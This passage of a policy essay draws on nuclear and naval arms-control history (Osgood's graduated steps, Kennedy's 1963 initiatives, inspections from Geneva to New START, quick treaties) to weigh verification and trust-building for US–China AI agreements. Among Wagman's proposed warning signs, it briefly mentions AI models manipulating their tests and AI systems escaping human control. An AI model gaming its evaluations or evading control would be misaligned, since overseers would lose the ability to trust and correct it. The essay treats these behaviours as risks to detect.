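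Starting small limits what a cheat can take but delays the benefits of full cooperation. It is worthwhile if cheats are common or a betrayal would do great harm. In the basic game, immediate full trust made sense if at least about 16 percent of receivers were trustworthy, because a betrayed sender lost only one round's payoff. A state that expects a secret AI breakout to be decisive would need far more confidence in its rival before extending full trust, which strengthens the case for starting small.

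### From students to states

These experiments can show whether people respond to rising stakes roughly as the theory predicts. The experimenters assigned people to different schedules at random, which historians cannot do with governments. If starting small had failed even under these simple conditions, there would be little reason to expect it to work between rival states.

The results are much weaker evidence of how often it would work between states. The Beijing players earned about three dollars each and did not risk losing a war. They played anonymously and could not talk to each other, while diplomats can explain a step and ask about the response. Governments also have to persuade legislatures, armed forces and allies. Most importantly, the experimenters provided verification by showing every player the result at the end of the round. The experiments therefore did not test whether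 small steps would build trust between states that cannot see whether the other side has complied.

### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

President Kennedy's diplomacy with the Soviet Union in 1963 is a natural historical test of Osgood's method. Kennedy knew of Osgood's book, according to Bunn. That April, the journalist Norman Cousins returned from Moscow and reported that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's lukewarm response to him. According to American University, Kennedy asked how he could show he was sincere, and Cousins urged him to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War.

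In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union and pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On July 25, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The next day, according to State Department records, Khrushchev called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

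The two sides then took other reciprocal steps, according to Bunn's article for the Belfer Center. They reduced their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops at the front in Central Europe. Bunn concludes that the method worked.

The order of events fits Osgood's theory, but the speech cannot have been the only cause. Kennedy announced in the speech that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, so Khrushchev had agreed to them before he heard the pledge. Both leaders had also been through the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, which gave them a strong reason to seek an agreement whatever they thought of each other's character.

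The pledge itself also revealed little. Kennedy could withdraw it at any time, and it covered explosions the Soviets could detect from outside American territory. A Soviet leader who planned to cheat elsewhere could have made the same pledge without giving up much. The speech may have been more convincing because it was politically risky. Kennedy's advisers prepared it without input from the CIA, the State Department or the military chiefs, which suggests they expected resistance.

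The early steps did not lead to harder agreements, which suggests they had not built enough trust. Underground testing continued, and the superpowers could not agree on inspections for either a full test ban or the missile freeze they discussed in 1964. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied these events as "the Kennedy experiment," thought the initiatives stopped partly because their success was raising Western hopes faster than the administration wanted. West Germany was also objecting, and an election was approaching. Reciprocal steps went further in the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, but under very different political conditions.

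The events of 1963 are therefore good evidence that conciliatory steps can help two governments complete an agreement they already want and can verify, but weak evidence that such steps make a suspicious government willing to admit inspectors.

### Whether cheap steps are worth taking

Many first steps between rivals are confidence-building measures such as hotlines. One objection is that these reveal very little about a state's willingness to accept limits. A government that intends to race as fast as it can still wants to avoid an accidental war, so it would install a hotline, as would a trustworthy government. In the worked example, this would mean that every cheat passes the test.

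Steps that risk little can still be useful for other reasons. Officials who run a hotline learn whom to call and how the other government makes decisions, and they can agree on what counts as an emergency before one happens. Cousins's trips to Moscow worked somewhat like this. The messages he carried let Kennedy find out what was bothering Khrushchev, although his willingness to carry them was no evidence that either leader was trustworthy. An incident channel between the United States and China could help in the same way if an AI system caused serious harm and each government suspected the other.

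The success of such a channel is not evidence that a rival would also accept limits on its AI systems. Agreeing to steps that a cheat would want to refuse, such as giving advance notice of its largest training runs or access to a data centre, would be better evidence. However, because of the transparency-security trade-off, a trustworthy government may also refuse them, and its rival could mistake caution for bad faith.

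### A pact without trust

Rivals might not need trust if each could check the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact based on such checks. Wagman, who used to work on international efforts against money laundering, accepts that neither government will slow down if it believes the other is secretly racing ahead. She also doesn't expect them to agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI. But both would lose if AI systems escaped human control or helped someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

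Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of AI development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual increases in computing power. The governments would not have to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and aims instead to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better choice.

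The payoffs for states A and B show how penalties can make up for imperfect detection. Without a penalty, B needed at least an even chance of catching A in time. If a state caught cheating also loses 2 through sanctions or lost trade, the average gain from cheating falls from 4 − 2*p* to 4 − 4*p*, and a one-in-four chance of detection is enough, whatever B thinks of A's character.

But if an undetected lead is worth 10, the same penalty lowers the required chance of detection only from 87.5 percent to 70 percent. Such a pact would also need the kind of access that rivals have often refused. Independent evaluators inside AI companies, an idea Wagman takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could check each laboratory, but Wagman points out that they would not by themselves tell Washington whether Beijing was complying. And penalties deter a state only if others can still impose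 them, which might not be possible once a rival has a decisive lead in AI.

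## How nuclear rivals built the means to verify

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other's inspectors in. In 1958 their scientists were still arguing about how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and by 2011 American inspectors were counting the warheads on individual Russian missiles. Building the tools took only part of those five decades, and for much of the period the rivals had tools they would not use. The history therefore only partly supports the view of sequenced diplomacy's advocates that verification has to grow in steps.

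| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | New verification tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Legal protection for spy satellites; a standing commission |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 | Measuring each other's explosions on site (added in 1990) |
| Stockholm Document (political, not legally binding) | January 1984 | September 1986 | January 1987 | Inspection of military exercises, with no right to refuse |
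| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | Inspection of missile bases and a factory on each side |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | Inspection of long-range forces; serial numbers for mobile missiles |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Worldwide monitoring network |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Counting the warheads actually on a missile |

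### Telling a test from an earthquake

On July 1, 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to design a system for policing a ban on nuclear tests. At the time, the only data from an underground nuclear test came from one American explosion, Rainier, the previous September (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

Western experts estimated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of tremors as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. The two sides compromised on a weaker standard of five kilotons, which would require 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Scoville, a participant, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, held in the CIA's archives, that each post might need 30 specialists. At that rate, the land posts alone would have needed about 5,000.

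Even this network would have left 20 to 100 tremors a year unexplained, depending on the estimate. Western delegates wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious one, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Scoville left the conference encouraged. For weeks, Soviet delegates had resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently because they feared spying. They finally accepted flights over national territory, in the host country's planes with foreign observers on board. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of testing on the basis of its report.

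The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that new tests in Nevada suggested detection was harder than previously thought. The number of earthquakes that resembled an explosion of a given size was perhaps ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than data from the earlier Rainier test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

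The lack of verification tools was a real obstacle in these years. Richards and Zavales write that the American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently favoured a comprehensive ban, and that doubts about seismology did much to prevent one. That failure prompted both superpowers to pay for better instruments and research. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

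That did not produce a ban, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed. Sceptics could still argue that a country might hide a test by muffling the blast in a large cavern, but governments also wanted to keep testing. Weak verification therefore explains the failure in 1963 much better than it explains the lack of a ban over the next thirty years.

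### Satellites and a promise not to hide

In the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), negotiators avoided the inspection problem. Researchers had worked intensively on ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a short history based on State Department material. By 1969 both superpowers were photographing each other from orbit.

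The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles gave this spying legal protection. Under Article V (text from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group), each side agreed to rely on its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately conceal anything from them. Blinding a satellite or hiding a new silo therefore became a violation in itself. The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions privately before they became public accusations.

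Negotiators could limit only what a satellite could count, so they capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

### Inspectors at exercises and missile bases

The Soviet Union first accepted inspections of military activity on its own territory in an agreement about military exercises. Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, began meeting in Stockholm in January 1984 to discuss reducing the risk of war in Europe. They spent the first eighteen months mostly debating what the conference was for. In the late summer of 1986 the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections, and the delegates finished the agreement in September.

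In the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the participating states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and exchange annual calendars of them. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that each had to come from a different country. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, found that the official reports on 18 inspections suggested a will to comply in every case, although there were rumours that some hosts or inspectors had not respected the spirit of the agreement.

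Troops on exercise are less sensitive than missiles, so Stockholm was a modest test. Fifteen months later, the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Verification began with a data exchange. Each side declared the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles, launchers and related items. In the first months, inspectors visited the declared sites to check the lists, and the two sides together recorded 7,681 items, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors also checked each missile's standard length, diameter and weight so later teams could identify it.

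Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team at the first Soviet elimination in August 1988. When a rainstorm interrupted the measurements, several inspectors took shelter inside the missile's canister.

Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, 20 a year at first and fewer later. Each could keep inspectors permanently outside one missile factory, and the Americans monitored the plant with the radiation scanner at its gate. A Special Verification Commission handled disputes. When the Federation of American Scientists later counted, American teams had carried out 452 inspections and the United States had received 270 foreign teams.

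The two governments built this system quickly. The United States had no inspection agency when it signed the treaty in December 1987, and the Pentagon started one with 40 people, according to the reference article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspections began on July 1, 1988, and more than 230 took place in the first year. The Soviet defence ministry set up its own centre to manage them, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

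The treaty was also easier to verify than a numerical limit would have been. After the deadline, a single banned missile anywhere proved a violation, so inspectors did not have to establish a total. American negotiators had first demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site. When Moscow became willing to agree, officials in Washington considered what Soviet inspectors might see at American weapons plants and withdrew the demand.

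### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 settled a technical argument that had held up a treaty for over a decade. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from far away, and some suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit.

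At a summit in December 1987, the two governments decided to try out their methods together. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada the following August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion.

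Both sides also compared these results with readings from distant seismometers. The hard rock beneath the Soviet test site carries tremors unusually well, so Soviet tests had looked larger than they were to anyone who assumed its geology matched Nevada's. The experiment took about nine months to arrange and carry out. The governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

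### One missile under New START

START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspection to the long-range weapons at the centre of both arsenals. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by a formula, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Both sides had started with more than 10,000 and were below the limit by December 2001. Inspectors made more than 1,000 visits over the treaty's fifteen years. Its successor, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, although the two treaties counted warheads differently.

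Under New START, Russia listed each long-range missile in a shared database with its type, location and unique identifier, a serial number that stayed with the missile for life. START I had required these identifiers only for mobile missiles. Under New START, the two sides also exchanged updated data on their forces every six months.

If Russia moved a missile to a repair depot, it had to notify the United States, and American satellites might also detect the move. American inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, check the identifiers there against the database, and choose a missile for a warhead count. Under START I, officials had credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, whether or not it carried that many.

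A missile not listed in the database would have been evidence of a violation even if Russia's declared total was within the limit. A state that cheated therefore had to hide the weapon, its movements and its maintenance crews from satellites and inspectors for as long as the weapon existed.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A State Department table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, divides these into ten for bases with deployed weapons and eight for other sites. By early 2019 the two sides had carried out 294 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reported that they had exchanged 23,609 notifications by April 2022.

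A quota of this size could deter cheating on a scale that mattered militarily, but not the addition of a few warheads. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors who counted the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles a year would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 96 percent chance within three years. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance in the first year would be about 10 percent.

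New START also had a commission for disputes, where Russia complained that it could not confirm that launchers the United States had converted to non-nuclear use would stay that way. The Americans replied that they had followed the agreed procedure and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. The disagreement lasted for years without stopping inspections. Negotiators had tried to prevent smaller disputes by settling details in advance, down to the inspectors' right to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

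### Why New START took one year and START I took nine

START I took from June 1982 to July 1991 to negotiate and sign, while New START took from May 2009 to April 2010. Much of the difference came from experience. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that New START's verification rules were adapted from START I's. Both sides already had trained inspectors, agreed definitions and years of data about each other's forces. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections*, the head of the American inspection agency said that fewer visits would be necessary partly because inspectors knew the Russian systems.

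But verification was only one cause of START I's delay. Soviet negotiators left the nuclear talks in late 1983 after American missiles arrived in Europe, and did not return until March 1985. The two sides then argued for years over American plans for missile defence in space. After they signed, the treaty took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its nuclear weapons in four countries.

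New START was also less ambitious. Its warhead limit was about 30 percent below the previous one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and neither government had to change its plans much. Both had a reason to hurry, since START I would expire in December 2009.

In 2002 the United States and Russia reached a treaty even more quickly, agreeing on a lower warhead limit after about six months with no new verification provisions. They could do so partly because START I inspections were still taking place. Rivals with a working inspection system can negotiate further limits quickly, but that speed is weak evidence of how long the first system must take.

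### A monitoring network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, shows that governments can build much of a verification system before a treaty takes effect. After it opened for signature in 1996, an international commission in Vienna began building a network to detect violations. The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which now operate. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, close to the number of land posts that the Geneva experts proposed in 1958.

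The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The commission's staff have rehearsed on-site inspections but cannot carry them out until the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents doubted both that it could be verified and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Most of the network did not exist yet. The argument that the treaty can't be verified has since become much weaker, but the Senate has not voted again. Although the network has not led the remaining states to join, it has been useful because a government considering a secret test has to expect that other countries will detect it.

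### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no binding replacement. President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. Washington wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

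That leaves a political promise with no agreed way to check it. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, a defence of Trump's decision, former Pentagon official Schneider (2026) objects that Putin's offer included no verification. The objection is fair, but letting the treaty expire did not restore inspections either.

Talks on a replacement have barely begun. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva in February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions.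 On November 20, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China too, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

The inspection system stopped working long before the treaty expired. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and soon stopped sending notifications.

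Satellites could replace only part of what was lost. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) cites American assessments that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for part of 2024. Without inspectors to count the warheads, the United States could not be sure. The Federation's researchers have proposed that rivals help each other count missile launchers and bombers by satellite, without visits. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

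Skills and information also deteriorate without use. The shared database becomes less accurate with every undeclared move, and inspectors retire or change jobs. The Federation adds that American budget cuts have reduced the capacity to carry out a new agreement. The written rules survive, so negotiators would not start from nothing. Still, the Kremlin's spokesman expects negotiations on a replacement to take "a long time" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

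The INF Treaty shows the risk of letting inspections lapse while the limits they check remain in force. Its inspection rights ended in 2001, after thirteen years. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, neither side had a standing right to inspect the other's sites, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Did rivals lack the tools or the will?

The first INF inspections took place thirty years after the Geneva conference, but building an inspectorate did not take thirty years. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. His government accepted inspections of military exercises about eighteen months later, and American inspectors were at Soviet missile bases within three and a half years of his taking office. Soviet policy changed because the new leadership valued secrecy less and wanted to spend less on the arms race, not because of any new invention.

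Once the superpowers had agreed to inspections, they needed only months to organize them. The claim that verification takes decades is more accurate for tools that depend on new science. Seismologists needed most of the 1960s to meet the standard the United States had set for a test ban, and goodwill in 1958 could not have supplied the missing data.

Political will helps explain both the progress on verification in the late 1980s and the collapse of New START, when inspections ended although both sides knew how to do them. But Gorbachev's negotiators and their American counterparts also relied heavily on what earlier monitoring had established. By 1987, American analysts had watched Soviet missile bases from space for more than two decades and could compare Moscow's declarations with their own estimates. Without that knowledge, the first data exchange would have been much harder to believe,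 and Washington might have insisted on access that it was unwilling to give in return.

Historians cannot know what would have happened if a willing Soviet leader had been in power in 1965, before satellites were available, so they cannot tell how much each earlier step mattered. The history does suggest that governments should start developing new verification instruments early, because a new leader can reverse a policy on inspections within a year or two but cannot speed up that research.

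## Agreements reached quickly, and what they rested on

Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons within weeks, though the superpowers took decades to accept inspections. The United States, Britain and Japan ended a battleship race after twelve weeks of talks in 1921–22. In 1963, Soviet, American and British negotiators concluded a nuclear test ban in eleven days. The table compares these cases with two other fast agreements and two sweeping nuclear proposals that failed.

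| Case | What was offered | Time taken | How rivals could check | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Scrapping battleships and capping the rest | 12 weeks, after months of American preparation | Exchanged ship data, naval attachés, newspapers | In force 1923–1936; ended after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan | International control of nuclear technology, then American nuclear disarmament | Over 6 months from offer to vote in 1946, after 7 months of preparation | An international authority running the plants | Never adopted |
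| Partial Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | 11 days in July 1963, after almost 5 years of talks | Each state's own sensors | In force since October 1963; underground tests continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A complete ban on biological weapons | 8 months from agreed superpower draft to signature in April 1972; over 3 years from the first British proposal | No inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | In force since March 1975; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
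| Reykjavik summit | Halving long-range nuclear forces, then abolishing ballistic missiles | 2 days in October 1986, after 19 months of talks | Inspections, accepted in principle | No deal; parts of it became the INF Treaty and START I |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons | 8 days in autumn 1991, with almost no negotiation | No agreed method | Thousands of weapons withdrawn; doubts about whether Russia finished |

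### A naval treaty in twelve weeks

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Japan's naval budget grew more than fivefold in six years and took almost a third of national spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In 1921 the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 percent and the British economy by 9.7 percent. The United States could afford to outbuild both, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for a conference on cutting naval spending.

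The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, prepared a detailed plan in secret and revealed it on the opening day, November 12, 1921. He proposed halting construction for ten years and scrapping 66 capital ships totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to the Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). The three navies eventually gave up about 95 percent as much tonnage as he had proposed, based on figures in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

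The delegates signed the treaty on February 6, 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty did not enter into force until August 17, 1923, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922), but American shipyards stopped work on the cancelled ships within days of the signing.

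This agreement was fast and also close to a grand bargain. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength and accepted 60 percent. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), the conference also produced two other major treaties, which dealt with the powers' possessions in the Pacific and their conduct in China. Linking ships to bases helped Hughes close the deal, and he gave up little by doing so because he expected Congress to refuse money for the bases anyway.

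The treaty had no inspectors, but the information navies could get without them was adequate for monitoring battleships. Each navy had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and give its size. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found no sign that the negotiators had considered a body to check compliance. American naval attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on newspapers and the Japanese navy's own publications, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum.

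The conference succeeded partly by leaving out what the powers could not settle. It put no limit on the total number of cruisers or submarines, and the powers went on to compete in those instead. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit them. The five powers did not sign a treaty covering them until April 1930, so the second step took eight years. France and Italy did not accept that treaty's main limits.

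### Two sweeping nuclear offers

In June 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its negotiator at the United Nations, proposed that it give them up in stages as an international authority took control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the authority would own or manage the plants and materials needed for a bomb, so it would rely less on inspecting facilities run by others. The American report behind the plan argued that an agency limited to policing would not know enough to recognize new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added a demand that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

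Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept the controls or give up its veto while the United States still had bombs. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

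A smaller agreement would probably have failed just as the Baruch Plan did, though people often cite the plan as proof that grand bargains ask for too much. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. One conversation is thin evidence, but it fits what Moscow did. The Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and any agreement with real inspections would have hindered that work.

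The Reykjavik summit is a better example of linkage preventing a deal. On October 11 and 12, 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Ronald Reagan a package that would halve both sides' long-range nuclear forces and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. By the second afternoon the two leaders were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States also confine research on missile defence in space to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without signing anything.

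The grand bargain attempted at the Reykjavik summit failed, but parts of it survived in later treaties. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles from the rest of the package, and the two governments signed the INF Treaty that December. START I later adopted the limits on long-range forces that officials had worked out overnight at Reykjavik. Without the summit, each leader would have known much less about what the other might accept.

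Linking issues made an agreement possible at Washington but blocked one at Reykjavik that both sides were ready to make, so these cases do not support a rule that grand bargains fail. The outcome depended on whether the added issue gave a reluctant government something it wanted or gave another government a reason to refuse.

### Eleven days in Moscow

The final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty ran from July 15 to July 25, 1963. Foreign ministers signed the treaty on August 5, and it entered into force on October 10. But formal negotiations had opened in Geneva in October 1958, so the whole effort took almost five years.

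Much of the drafting was done by 1963. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had offered a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which the Soviet Union rejected. Khrushchev removed the main obstacle to that limited ban when he withdrew his offer of inspections in the summer of 1963. The three governments could finish quickly because they left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

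After signing the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never again tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. France and China did not sign and went on testing above ground for years. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the three signatories could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

### Matching cuts without a treaty

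The fastest reductions came from two speeches. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5. Both presidents also took some long-range missiles off alert, but the main cuts were to short-range weapons. Both governments withdrew thousands of them.

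Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Short-range weapons were especially troubling because there were so many, spread over several republics. They had also lost much of their purpose, since the Soviet-led military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved in July. Each president was asking the other to give up weapons that now endangered their owner more than they helped.

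That helps explain why they needed no verification. In the earlier example, states A and B each gain by advancing while the other holds back, but here neither side had much to gain by secretly keeping the weapons. The lack of verification mattered later, when American officials came to doubt that Russia had made all its promised cuts and they had no right to inspect. Either government could also have reversed its decision without breaking a treaty.

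### What made speed possible

In all three successes, the governments already wanted the restraint for their own reasons. The naval powers wanted to save money, Kennedy and Khrushchev faced public alarm about fallout, and in 1991 both presidents wanted short-range weapons under secure control. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found that saving money mattered at least as much as the desire for peace in producing naval limits. It also found that the push for arms control usually came from civilian leaders, not military professionals.

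The two treaties were also narrow. Negotiators set no limit on the number of cruisers in 1922 and left out underground tests in 1963. This made agreement easier, but rivals could put more effort into what the treaties still allowed. After 1922, for example, navies converted unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war.

Rival states could see from outside whether others were complying with limits on battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests, but they could not do this for short-range nuclear warheads in storage. Visibility therefore seems to matter most when a government would gain from cheating. Countries also agreed quickly on the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, but it did not require rivals to open military sites.

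Years of earlier talks helped produce the test ban, but the naval treaty had only months of preparation. It was harder to predict how a lagging power would respond. Japan accepted an inferior position in 1921 because it could not afford the naval race and received a concession on bases that improved its security close to home. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to be frozen in an inferior position, since Stalin's government was willing to pay for a bomb and Baruch offered it little that it valued more.

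Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a rapid détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He accepts that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but argues that China should want limits sooner because it is behind and has to fear a pre-emptive American cyberattack. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, however, and it responded by building faster. To behave like Japan in 1921, China would probably have to find the race unaffordable or receive something substantial in return.

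### Whether a shock would be enough

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger could change what governments are willing to do. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as signs that threats on this scale can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. They make this point briefly in the introduction to a technical report, and add that states might still insist on verification.

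On September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a binding resolution that required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. China and Russia both voted for it. But the resolution targeted terrorists, whom all the major powers opposed, and did not require any of those powers to limit its own weapons. It is a good precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from criminals. Ferguson proposes a regime of this kind to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find serious flaws in widely used software. The resolution is a poor precedent for limits on what Washington and Beijing themselves may train.

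The Cuban missile crisis is closer to the AI case because the two rivals had to restrain themselves. Within ten months of the crisis they had agreed on a hotline and signed a test ban, but the ban did not cover underground tests. Their leaders discussed banning those the same year. Fear of war made both governments more willing to agree, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

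Other shocks have not led to cooperation, and some have set it back. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was the greatest shock of the nuclear age, and the Baruch Plan failed the following year. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. Looking only at the Cuban missile crisis and September 11 would lead someone to overestimate how often a crisis leads to cooperation.

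A crisis may still matter a great deal if the groundwork exists. In 1963 the negotiators had a draft treaty and sensors that could check most of it. If a serious AI incident happened tomorrow, governments could quickly agree to share information, but they would have no tested way to confirm that a rival had stopped a training run. Baker and colleagues write that research and pilot programmes will determine whether governments looking for verification tools find tested ones or only a few early ideas.

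### The case against signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is much more pessimistic about treaties between great powers. It argues that they go wrong when a rival either leaves openly and builds while its former partners are still constrained, as Japan did with the naval treaty, or stays in and cheats secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute supports talking to China about AI risks and setting up channels for crises, but it opposes any enforceable limit.

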